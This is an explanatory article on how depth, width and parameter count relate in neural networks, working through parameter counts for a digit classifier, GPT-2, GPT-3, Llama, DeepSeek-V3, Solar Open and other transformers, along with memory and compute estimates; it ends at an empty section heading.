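# Depth, width and parameter count in neural networks

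## Weights, layers and width

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer adjusts to fit examples. It consists of many small computing units arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through in turn. Width is roughly the number of values each layer passes to the next. The parameter count is the figure people quote most often, and developers sometimes include it in a model's name. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

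Depth and width largely determine a network's parameter count. The count grows in proportion to the number of layers and roughly with the square of their width, so a network with few layers seldom has billions of parameters unless those layers are very wide. Researchers have used proofs, training experiments and measurements inside trained models to study the harder question of whether the balance of depth and width still matters when two networks have the same parameter count.

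### Units, weights and biases

A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, the bias. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input with a large positive weight pushes the output up strongly, and one with a negative weight pushes it down. The bias shifts the point at which the unit starts to respond. The weights and biases together are the parameters, though many writers call both "weights", which makes little difference because there are so few biases.

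A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. Their weights form a matrix with one row per unit and one column per input. The layer multiplies this matrix by the inputs, adds the biases, and applies a nonlinear function. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka gives the example of a layer with five inputs and three outputs. If every unit connects to every input, the layer has 5 × 3 = 15 weights and three biases, or 18 parameters.

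### A digit classifier, counted by hand

The same rule applies to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. MNIST is a public collection of scanned handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. In this example, a layer of 100 units takes in those 784 values, and a layer of 10 output units, one for each digit, takes in the 100 results. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value. The 100 units in the middle are called a hidden layer because they are neither inputs nor outputs.

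The hidden layer has 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights and 100 biases, so 78,500 parameters. The output layer has 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights and 10 biases, so 1,010. The total is 79,510. (Some textbooks count the pixels as a layer too and call this a three-layer network. The pixels have no parameters, and counting only layers with weights gives a depth of two.)

The nonlinear step adds no parameters, but without it most of the parameters would be useless. Two successive matrix multiplications are equivalent to multiplication by a single combined matrix. Without the nonlinear step in the hidden layer, the classifier could compute only what a single layer from 784 inputs to 10 outputs can compute with 7,850 parameters, so the other 71,660 would not extend what it can compute. An exercise in Google's *Neural networks*, a page of an introductory course, shows that a simple linear model remains linear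 however a student changes its weights and biases.

A second hidden layer of 100 units, placed after the first, needs 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases. This adds 10,100 parameters and brings the total to 89,610. Each further hidden layer of the same width adds another 10,100, so the parameter count grows linearly with depth.

The number of weights in the matrix between two hidden layers is the product of the layers' widths. Doubling both widths from 100 to 200 units therefore increases the number of weights from 10,000 to 40,000.

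In a shallow classifier this effect is hard to see. Most of the parameters sit in the first matrix, and one side of that matrix stays at 784 however wide the hidden layer becomes. The squared growth takes over only as hidden layers pile up:

| Hidden layers | Parameters at 100 units per layer | Parameters at 200 units per layer | Growth from doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,510 | 159,010 | 2.0 times |
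| 2 | 89,610 | 199,210 | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 170,410 | 520,810 | 3.1 times |
| 100 | 1,079,410 | 4,138,810 | 3.8 times |

### Training and loss

A training program sets the network's 79,510 parameters. It starts them at random values, runs an example through the network and compares the output with the correct answer to compute the loss, a number that measures the error. For every parameter, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with more examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. A person chooses the step size, called the learning rate, as well as the depth and width of the network. These settings do not count as parameters.

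The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss rather than to increase the share of correct answers, because even a tiny change to the weights almost always changes the loss slightly. The same change usually leaves the number of correctly classified images unchanged, so that number doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, reports results for the network counted above. After 30 passes through 50,000 training images, the network classified 96.59% of 10,000 unseen test images correctly. A version with 30 hidden units, and therefore 23,860 parameters, reached 95.42%. Each figure is the best of three runs, and readers who repeated the experiment got quite variable results, so the gain of about one percentage point from more than tripling the parameters is only a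 rough estimate.

In a failed run in the same chapter, the 79,510-parameter network was trained with a learning rate 3,000 times smaller and got 21.42% of the test images right after 30 passes through the training data. That is slightly worse than guessing each digit from the overall darkness of the image, which gets 22.25% right.

The amount of training data can make a large difference too. A tutorial from NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, trains the same network without biases (79,400 weights) on only 1,000 images. Between the first pass and the twentieth, its error on test images fell from 0.680 to 0.436 and its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 78.4%, which is 18 points below the textbook's result. The 110 missing biases explain hardly any of this gap. The shortage of data may not explain all of it either, because the two programs differ in several other ways, including the nonlinear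 function and the number of passes.

### The transformer in outline

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer language model takes in a text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin show a German title by Einstein in which 12 words become 27 tokens. The vocabulary is the fixed list of distinct tokens a model can handle, and V is its length.

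A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers. The number d is the transformer's width, also called the embedding dimension, hidden size or model dimension. Jurafsky and Martin mention 768 and 1,024 as possible values. The vectors come from a table with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, so the table holds V × d parameters, which training adjusts like any others. *Why so big?*, a Calvin University teaching notebook on parameter counts, uses a toy vocabulary of 256 tokens and a width of 5, which give a table of 1,280 parameters.

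The vectors then pass through a stack of L blocks, and L is the depth. Each block computes an update to every token's vector and adds it on. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule in a form equivalent to this:

vector after block ℓ = vector before block ℓ + attention update + feed-forward update

Each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the results of early blocks can remain available much later in the stack. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Only vectors of equal length can be added, so the width d stays the same from the first block to the last. Both dimensions of most matrices in a transformer therefore grow with d, and a standard design with L blocks has about 12 × L × d² parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

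Attention is the part of the block that moves information between tokens. For each position in the text, it calculates how relevant every earlier position is and mixes in information from those positions accordingly. After "Marie Curie was born in", a good prediction depends on words several places back, and attention brings information about them to the end of the sentence. The literature calls the relevance figures "attention weights", which is confusing because they are not parameters. The model calculates them afresh for every text, using learned matrices that are parameters.

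The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. It is a small network much like the digit classifier. One matrix expands the vector from length d to the feed-forward width, or d_ff, a nonlinear step follows, and a second matrix returns the result to length d. The feed-forward width is often about four times d. "Width" without qualification means d.

After the last block, a matrix turns the last token's vector into V scores, one per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again to get the next one.

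### Loss, benchmark scores and aspect ratio

A language model's loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "that" at 0.08. The loss is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 at every position. Papers normally report the average loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on.

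A benchmark score is the share of tasks in a fixed test that a model gets right. One widely used test, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, including medicine, law and mathematics. Loss and benchmark scores tend to improve together, but two models with the same loss can score differently. The findings of some experiments on network shape depend on that difference.

*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definitions for transformers: width is the hidden dimension, d, and depth is the number of blocks, L. A block contains several matrices, so one "layer" of a transformer contains much more than one layer of the digit classifier. The aspect ratio is width divided by depth, d/L. At a width of 1,024, a model with 8 blocks has an aspect ratio of 128 and is wide and shallow, while a model with 64 blocks has a ratio of 16 and is deep and narrow.

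McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models with 3 to 80 blocks and widths from 256 to 3,072. They chose this spread because earlier research and commercial models mostly lie near a single line when plotted by width and depth. Developers usually make bigger models both deeper and wider, so it is hard to separate the effects of depth and width using released models alone.

### Three quantities that go by the name of size

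People may call a model large because of the number of weights it stores, the computation it performs for each token, or the amount of text it trained on. Storage is the simplest of these measures. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter.

In an ordinary transformer, computation per token is roughly proportional to the parameter count, because most weights are used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes about three times as much computation because it also involves working out how to correct the weights, which gives a popular rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. McLeish and colleagues found this rule too crude for comparing very wide models with very narrow ones, and wrote their own function to count operations.

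In some designs, the number of stored weights does not indicate how much computation the model does per token. The vocabulary table is a minor example, since it holds V × d parameters but looking up a token uses only one row of d numbers. A mixture-of-experts model stores many feed-forward parts in each layer but uses only a few of them for any one token. Other models run the same block several times, so they perform more computation than their stored weights would suggest.

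The amount of training data is another separate choice. Llama 3.1 405B trained on over 15 trillion tokens, about 37 per parameter, and by the rule of thumb its training took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer with the same computing budget could have trained a model half the size on twice as much text. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers often prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because a very big model is expensive every time someone uses it.

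## How to count the parameters of a transformer

A standard transformer with L blocks of width d has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables, which can be large. The formula adds up the six matrices in one block, four for attention and two for the feed-forward part, and multiplies by the number of blocks. It also leaves out small components such as biases, which barely affect the total.

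### Six matrices in a block

Attention multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get the token's query, key and value. To work out how relevant an earlier token is to a later one, the model multiplies the later token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then mixes the tokens' values in proportion to their relevance. A fourth matrix transforms the mixture before the block adds it to the residual stream. In the standard design, each of the four matrices takes in d numbers and outputs d numbers, so each has d × d weights and attention has 4d² in total.

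Models split the queries, keys and values into shorter pieces called heads, and each head calculates its own relevance figures. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 heads of length 64. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the model's width, the split doesn't change the number of weights.

With d_ff = 4d, each of the two feed-forward matrices has 4d² weights, and together they have 8d². The whole block therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d², two-thirds of it in the feed-forward part. A stack of L blocks, each with its own weights, has

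N ≈ 12 × L × d²

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave a more general version, N ≈ 2 × d × L × (2 × d_attn + d_ff), where d_attn is the combined length of the heads. It reduces to the short formula when d_attn = d and d_ff = 4d. They left the embedding parameters out of N because loss followed a much cleaner trend when they plotted it against the remaining weights.

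### GPT-2 small, to the last parameter

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. It is long out of date, but OpenAI published all of its dimensions, while the developers of the strongest closed models no longer publish theirs.

The short formula gives 12 × 12 × 768² = 84,934,656 parameters. The largest part it leaves out is the vocabulary table, which has V × d weights. GPT-2 uses this table both to turn tokens into vectors and, after the last block, to turn a vector back into token scores, an arrangement called tied embeddings. A separate table for the second step would add another 38.6 million parameters and bring the model to about 163 million.

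GPT-2 also learns one vector for each position in the text and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. Without some signal of position, the relevance calculation would depend on which tokens came earlier but not on their order.

Each of the four attention matrices has d biases, the expanding feed-forward matrix has 4d, and the contracting one has d, for a total of 9d per block. Each block also has two normalization steps. A normalization step rescales a vector to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another, so it has 2d parameters. One more normalization step follows the last block.

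| Part | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | V × d | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × d | 786,432 |
| Attention matrices | L × 4d² | 28,311,552 |
| Feed-forward matrices | L × 8d² | 56,623,104 |
| Biases | L × 9d | 82,944 |
| Normalization | L × 4d + 2d | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The interactive calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the same total. Biases and normalization make up about 0.1% of it, and most people ignore them. The vocabulary table holds 31% of this model's parameters, so a count without it would be far too low.

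### GPT-3 and Llama-2-7B

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has the same basic design as GPT-2, with 96 blocks and a width of 12,288. Each block has 12 × 12,288² ≈ 1.81 billion weights, so the 96 blocks have 173.9 billion. The vocabulary is the same as GPT-2's, so its table grows only in proportion to the width, to 618 million weights. With the 2,048 position vectors, the biases and the normalization parameters, the exact total is 174,604,259,328, which OpenAI rounded to 175 billion. The short formula's 173.9 billion is 0.4% too low.

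GPT-3 has 8 times as many blocks as GPT-2 small and is 16 times as wide. Its blocks therefore hold 8 × 16² = 2,048 times as many weights in total, with the greater width contributing a factor of 256 and the greater depth a factor of 8.

Llama-2-7B, from Meta (2023), needs a slightly different calculation. It has 32 blocks, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Attention is standard, with 4 × 4,096² = 67,108,864 weights per block. The feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two, with 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135,266,304 weights per block. The model has no biases. Each normalization step multiplies but does not add, so it has only d parameters. The model encodes position by rotating the queries and keys through fixed angles, which requires no parameters.

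Each block of Llama-2-7B has 202,383,360 parameters, so its 32 blocks have 6,476,267,520. The model does not tie its embeddings, so it also has two vocabulary tables of 131,072,000 weights each. Adding these and the parameters of the last normalization step gives 6,738,415,616, which is rounded up to 7B in the name.

### What newer designs change

Llama-2-7B has a third feed-forward matrix because its feed-forward part is gated. Two matrices each expand the token's vector from length d to d_ff. The model applies a nonlinear function to one result and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the other, so the first result controls how much of the second gets through. The remaining matrix brings the product back to length d. A gated feed-forward part therefore has 3 × d × d_ff weights. To keep the total at 8d², the feed-forward width has to shrink from 4d to 8d/3. For d = 4,096, that is about 10,923,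 and Meta's 11,008 is the next multiple of 256.

Grouped-query attention reduces the number of key and value weights. Several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the key and value matrices have fewer outputs. If the query heads have a combined length of d, attention has

2d² + 2d² × (key-value heads ÷ query heads)

weights. With 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads this is 2.25d² instead of 4d². The main purpose is to save memory while the model is running, not to reduce the parameter count. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and fewer heads mean less to keep.

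Designers have used the saved weights in different ways. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, lists the shapes of two Llama 3 models. *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411-exl2*, posted by the Hugging Face user bartowski, reproduces the configuration of Mistral Large, a 2024 model with the same width as GPT-3. The table below compares the short formula with a full count for each model. The full count includes two vocabulary tables for every model except GPT-3.

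| Model | Attention per block | Feed-forward per block | Whole block | 12 × L × d² | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4d² | 8d² | 12d² | 173.9 billion | 174.6 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 4d² | 8.06d² | 12.06d² | 6.44 billion | 6.74 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.25d² | 10.5d² | 12.75d² | 64.4 billion | 70.6 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.13d² | 9.75d² | 11.88d² | 405.9 billion | 405.9 billion |
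| Mistral Large | 2.17d² | 7d² | 9.17d² | 159.5 billion | 122.6 billion |

The near-perfect agreement for Llama 3.1 405B is a coincidence. Its blocks have slightly fewer weights than the formula assumes, and its two vocabulary tables, with 4.2 billion weights, almost exactly make up the difference. For Mistral Large the formula is 30% too high, because the feed-forward width is only 2.33 times d. With all these changes, the parameter count still grows with depth and with the square of width, as long as d_ff and the heads grow along with d. The factor of 12 comes from the conventions of the early designs.

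### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a block contains many feed-forward parts, called experts. For each token, a small matrix called the router computes a score for every expert, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. It weights their outputs by those scores and adds them up. Some designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token.

A mixture-of-experts model has both a total parameter count, which includes every weight it stores, and an active parameter count, which includes only the weights it uses for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters.

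*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the model down layer by layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 blocks and a width of 7,168. The first three blocks have ordinary gated feed-forward parts. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, all with a feed-forward width of 2,048, so the experts in one block have

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 × 257 = 11,318,329,344

weights. That is more than one and a half times the whole of Llama-2-7B, in a single block. Across 58 blocks the experts hold 656.5 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Attention accounts for 11.4 billion, the two vocabulary tables for 1.9 billion, and the three ordinary feed-forward parts for 1.2 billion.

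For each token, a block uses eight routed experts and the shared one. Nine experts of width 2,048 have a combined width of 18,432, which is exactly the feed-forward width of the three ordinary blocks. Each token therefore passes through about 396 million feed-forward weights in every block, with or without experts. Over 61 blocks that makes 24.2 billion. Attention and the routers bring the active count to 35.7 billion, and the vocabulary table that produces the output scores raises it to 36.6 billion. (Including the input table as well gives 37.6 billion. DeepSeek's round figure of 37 fits either choice.)

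The short formula gives 37.6 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which is close to the active count but far below the total. It matches the active count closely because the experts a token uses are together about as wide as an ordinary feed-forward part. The other 248 experts in each block add parameters without changing L or d, so depth and width alone can't determine the total size of a mixture of experts.

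Even together, the two counts don't determine the model's shape. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference* (2026) specifies it with five numbers: depth, width, the number of experts, the number active for each token, and the ratio of the model's width to an expert's width.

### An open model from 2026

Solar Open is a Korean and English model that the South Korean company Upstage released in January 2026. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), it has 48 blocks, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 196,608. Each block has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all of length 128, as well as 128 routed experts and one shared expert, all of width 1,280. Each token uses eight of the routed experts in a block.

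The query heads have a combined length of 64 × 128 = 8,192, twice the model's width, so the usual formula for grouped-query attention does not apply. The query and output matrices have 4,096 × 8,192 weights each, and the key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024 each. Attention has 75.5 million weights per block, or 4.5d². One expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,280 = 15,728,640 weights.

| Part | Stored | Used for one token |
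|---|---|---|
| Experts, 48 blocks | 97.39 billion | 6.79 billion |
| Attention, 48 blocks | 3.62 billion | 3.62 billion |
| Routers and normalization | 0.03 billion | 0.03 billion |
| Two vocabulary tables | 1.61 billion | 1.61 billion |
| Total | 102.65 billion | 12.05 billion |

Upstage reports that Solar Open has 102.6 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. If the input and output shared one vocabulary table, these counts would be 101.8 billion and 11.2 billion, so the model probably has two separate tables. The configuration also lists an "intermediate size" of 10,240. In similar models this is the width of the ordinary feed-forward layers, but Solar Open has none, so including them would make the count wrong.

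Parameter counts in model labels do not all follow one convention. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the developer's page for a model released in September 2026, gives 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B*, a deployment guide for the same model, gives 379.17 billion and 26.67 billion. ApX's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists a configuration with 61 blocks, a width of 6,144 and a vocabulary of 250,624. Counting from this configuration, with the first three blocks dense as IFM specifies, reproduces vLLM's figures exactly. Leaving out the two vocabulary tables gives 376.1 billion total and 23.6 billion active, so IFM's label probably excludes them. The difference matters more in small models. vLLM lists 5.06 billion stored parameters for the model in the same family labelled 3.7B.

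The developer of GLM-5, another open model from 2026, gives a total of 744 billion parameters, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, but the downloadable file contains 753,864,139,008. The gap of about 9.9 billion is close to the 9.7 billion weights in one block's experts, so the file may well include an extra block that the developer's figure excludes. DeepSeek-V3 had an add-on of this kind, trained to predict further tokens ahead, which users can discard when they run the model.

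### Memory

*Transformer Math 101* (EleutherAI, 2023) lists four bytes of memory per parameter for 32-bit numbers, two for 16-bit formats and one for 8-bit integers. The parameters of Llama-2-7B therefore take up 27 gigabytes at 32 bits, 13.5 at 16 bits and 6.7 at 8 bits. EleutherAI suggests allowing up to 20% more memory for everything else a running model needs.

Training takes far more memory. In a common setup, the training program stores each weight in a 16-bit format (two bytes) along with its gradient (two more), which indicates which way to adjust the weight. The optimizer AdamW, which makes the adjustments, keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages, for another 12 bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 108 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B, not counting the intermediate results of the computation.

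For a mixture of experts, the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may send the next token to any expert. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, even though each token uses about a twentieth of the weights.

A model can store different weights at different precisions. The version of K2-Horizon that IFM describes uses one byte per weight for the routed experts and two for everything else. The routed experts hold 367.8 billion of the 379.2 billion parameters, so this reduces the memory from 758 gigabytes to about 391. ApX lists 698 gigabytes for the full-precision version, which matches 375 billion parameters at two bytes each in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones.

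The stored keys and values also need memory, and the amount can't be calculated from the parameter count alone. In K2-Horizon, each token adds 61 × 2 × 8 × 128 numbers, or about 250,000 bytes at two bytes each. A text of the maximum length, 524,288 tokens, takes 131 gigabytes. This is 17% of the memory for the weights, so one such text uses most of EleutherAI's 20% allowance, and each additional text of that length needs another 131 gigabytes. Without grouped-query attention, the model would have 48 key-value heads instead of 8, and the same text would take 786 gigabytes, more than the weights themselves.

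### Operations per token

One multiplication and one addition per weight make about 2N operations per token, or roughly 350 billion for GPT-3.

The rule of thumb for training, 6N operations per token, combines 2N for the forward step and 4N for the backward step, which works back from the loss. The backward step takes twice as many operations because, for each matrix, the program does two calculations of about the same size as the original multiplication. One works out how the loss depends on the matrix's weights, and the other how it depends on the matrix's inputs, so that the program can continue to the layer before. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward step. EleutherAI notes that this adds at most one more forward step, so the hardware may do up to 8N operations per token.

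Developers use this arithmetic to choose a model's size before they train it. Upstage had 480 of Nvidia's B200 processors and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, so it settled on roughly 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters. The final model has 12 billion active parameters, for which the rule gives 6 × 12 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Finishing in 90 days would require each processor to sustain about 390 trillion operations per second.

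For a mixture of experts, N in these rules is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about an eleventh of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, even though Llama stores far fewer weights. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count instead would give an answer 18 times too high.

The rule also fails for long texts, because comparing tokens with each other takes operations but no parameters. For each earlier token, a block multiplies a query by a key and adds in a share of a value. Each step takes about 2d operations. A token in a text of n tokens has n/2 earlier tokens on average, so the extra operations come to 2 × n × d per block, or 2 × L × n × d for the model. Kaplan and colleagues give the same expression. This adds a fraction n/(12d) to 2N = 24 × L × d².

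For GPT-3, with 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that fraction is 1.4%, which is small enough to ignore. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because the models they mainly studied were much wider than n/12. Texts have since become far longer. For Llama 3.1 405B with 131,072 tokens, the extra computation is about two-thirds of 2N. Solar Open accepts texts of the same length but has far fewer active parameters per token. If every block attends to the whole text, comparing tokens takes about five times as many operations as applying all the weights in its blocks. Grouped-query attention does not reduce the number of comparisons, because every query head still makes its own.

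Very narrow models are the other main exception. The smallest model in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixtures of experts, has three layers of width 48, so the short formula gives 82,944 parameters. The version with no extra experts has 110,900 parameters outside the vocabulary tables, which fits a gated feed-forward part with d_ff kept at 4d, for 16d² per block. Including the tables, it has 9.7 million parameters, well over 100 times the short formula's answer.

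The operation count is wrong as well as the parameter count. The total implies two tables of about 100,000 rows each. Looking up a row in the first takes almost no computation, but the second requires a full matrix multiplication, which takes about 9.6 million operations per token, compared with 0.2 million for all three blocks. In a model this narrow, comparing tokens with each other takes as many operations as applying the blocks' own weights once a text reaches only 768 tokens.

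## Why networks with few layers usually have millions of weights

A transformer with few layers usually has only millions of weights because designers tend to make shallow models narrow too. In the formula N ≈ 12 × L × d², the depth L and the width d can be chosen independently. The table below applies this formula to six depths and six widths, leaving out the vocabulary tables.

| Layers | d = 512 | d = 768 | d = 1,024 | d = 2,048 | d = 4,096 | d = 12,288 |
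|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 million | 7.1 million | 12.6 million | 50.3 million | 201 million | 1.81 billion |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 14.2 million | 25.2 million | 101 million | 403 million | 3.62 billion |
| 8 | 25.2 million | 56.6 million | 101 million | 403 million | 1.61 billion | 14.5 billion |
| 12 | 37.7 million | 84.9 million | 151 million | 604 million | 2.42 billion | 21.7 billion |
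| 32 | 101 million | 226 million | 403 million | 1.61 billion | 6.44 billion | 58.0 billion |
| 96 | 302 million | 679 million | 1.21 billion | 4.83 billion | 19.3 billion | 173.9 billion |

A two-layer model can have 6.3 million weights or 3.6 billion, depending on its width. Doubling the width adds as many weights as quadrupling the number of layers. A model with 32 layers of width 512 has 100,663,296 weights, as does one with 8 layers of width 1,024 or one with 2 layers of width 2,048.

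Plain networks like the digit classifier have to be wider still, because each additional hidden layer has about d² weights instead of 12d². For a single matrix between two hidden layers to have a billion weights, each layer needs about 31,600 units. Using experts also fits many weights into few layers. One mixture-of-experts block in DeepSeek-V3 has over 11 billion.

### The width that gives a billion weights

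Solving the formula for width gives

d = √(N / 12L)

| Layers | Width for 1 million weights | Width for 1 billion weights | Aspect ratio at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 | 9,129 | 9,129 |
| 2 | 204 | 6,455 | 3,227 |
| 12 | 83 | 2,635 | 220 |
| 32 | 51 | 1,614 | 50 |
| 96 | 29 | 932 | 9.7 |

A width of 9,129 is large, but GPT-3 is wider. Larger weight counts are harder to reach with few layers. A two-layer model with 100 billion weights would need a width of about 64,550, more than five times GPT-3's.

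Kaplan and colleagues trained models that each had more than a billion weights but ranged from 6 to 207 layers. The 48-layer model in the table below has the same shape as the largest GPT-2 model.

| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Weights in the blocks | One vocabulary table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 billion | 216 million |
| 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 billion | 80 million |
| 207 | 768 | 3.7 | 1.47 billion | 39 million |

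The six-layer model has 1.3 billion weights, and its loss is within 3% of the 48-layer model's. The 207-layer model is no wider than GPT-2 small and has 17 times as many weights in its blocks only because it has more layers.

### Depth and width usually grow together

Few released models look like the first or last row of that table, because developers usually increase depth and width together. If the width is always 64 times the depth, the formula becomes

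N ≈ 12 × L × (64L)² = 49,152 × L³

Doubling the depth now doubles the width as well, so the number of weights grows by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8. Two layers of width 128 have about 393,000 weights, six layers of width 384 have 10.6 million, and twelve layers of width 768, as in GPT-2 small, have 84.9 million. At this ratio, networks with 3 to 27 layers have millions of weights, and those with 28 or more have over a billion.

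Some software has this convention built in. With Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a program for training small language models, the user sets only the depth, and the program calculates the width, learning rates and amount of training data. The default width is 64 times the depth, according to the documentation page *scaling laws*.

Twenty-four models with nanochat's design provide a check on the cubic formula. jkminder's *d12_optimized_286m_seed1* describes three sizes, with 12, 16 and 20 layers and widths of 768, 1,024 and 1,280. The published counts, minus the table that produces the output scores, are 84.9, 201.3 and 393.2 million weights, and the formula is never off by more than 1,200 weights.

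Other families follow the pattern more loosely. Pythia is a suite of eight models that EleutherAI built for research. EleutherAI's model page *Pythia-70M* lists the smallest with 6 layers of width 512 and the largest with 36 layers of width 5,120. The largest is 6 times as deep and 10 times as wide, so its blocks have 6 × 10² = 600 times as many weights. The ratio of width to depth varies between 43 and 142 across the suite, so a model with fewer layers can have more weights. The 1B model has only 16 layers and the 410M model has 24, but the 1B model is twice as wide, and its blocks have 806 million weights compared with 302 million.

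### Vocabulary tables in small models

A vocabulary table grows only in proportion to the width, so it takes up a larger share of a small model. Its V × d weights equal the 12 × L × d² in the blocks when

L × d = V / 12

For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, V/12 is about 4,190, so a model with 8 layers of width 524 has half its weights in the embedding table. In GPT-2 small, L × d is 9,216, and the table holds 31% of the weights. A model with separate input and output tables has half its weights in them when L × d is V/6, or about 8,380.

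One of the smaller models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had two layers of width 128, with 393,216 weights in its blocks and 6.4 million in its vocabulary table. When they counted the vocabulary tables, loss seemed to depend strongly on depth as well as on size. When they left the tables out, only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme shapes departed much from the common trend. A total count can make a small, shallow model look worse for its size than it is, because most of its weights are in the vocabulary table rather than in its layers.

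Gemma 3 270M, which Google released in August 2025, has more weights in its vocabulary table than in all its blocks. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) gives 170 million embedding parameters and 100 million in the blocks. The model's width is 640, according to *head_dim in config*, a discussion on its download page. Multiplying that width by the vocabulary of 262,144 tokens (Google's "256k" means 256 × 1,024) gives 167.8 million weights, which matches the published figure to the nearest ten million. Google chose the large vocabulary so that the model could handle rare and specialized tokens. The table's share of the weights falls to 30% in the 1B model and about 5% in the 27B model.

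Some newer models have several vocabulary-sized tables. The 12-layer nanochat model has an input table, an output table and six more that feed directly into attention. Together they hold 201 million of its 286 million weights. Gemma 4 E2B, from 2026, has a narrow table for each of its 35 layers. *Gemma 4* (2026), a technical blog post, gives the dimensions as 262,144 × 256 × 35, which comes to 2.35 billion weights. The whole model has 5.1 billion parameters, but the "E2B" in its name refers to the 2.3 billion "effective" parameters that remain without the embeddings. More than half of its weights are in tables, so it is a better example than Gemma 3 270M of how far the two counts can now diverge.

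| Model | Total parameters | In vocabulary tables | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4 million | 51.5 million | 73% |
| nanochat, 12 layers | 286 million | 201 million | 70% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 268 million | 168 million | 63% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.8 billion | 55% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 38.6 million | 31% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.01 billion | 206 million | 20% |
| Pythia-12B | 11.8 billion | 519 million | 4% |

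In the smallest networks, the embedding table can leave almost no room for layers. *NeuronFabric* (2026), a design for training transformers on a single chip, describes early experiments limited to 100,000 parameters. The results were worse than expected, although the training calculations passed their checks. For a collection of simple stories, the vocabulary had 1,501 tokens and the width was 64, so the table took 96,064 parameters. That left 3,936 for everything else, while one standard block of that width needs 49,152. A larger version, which reads text one byte at a time, uses only 6.7% of its parameters for the table and has 311,000 for its layers.

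### What designers do about the tables

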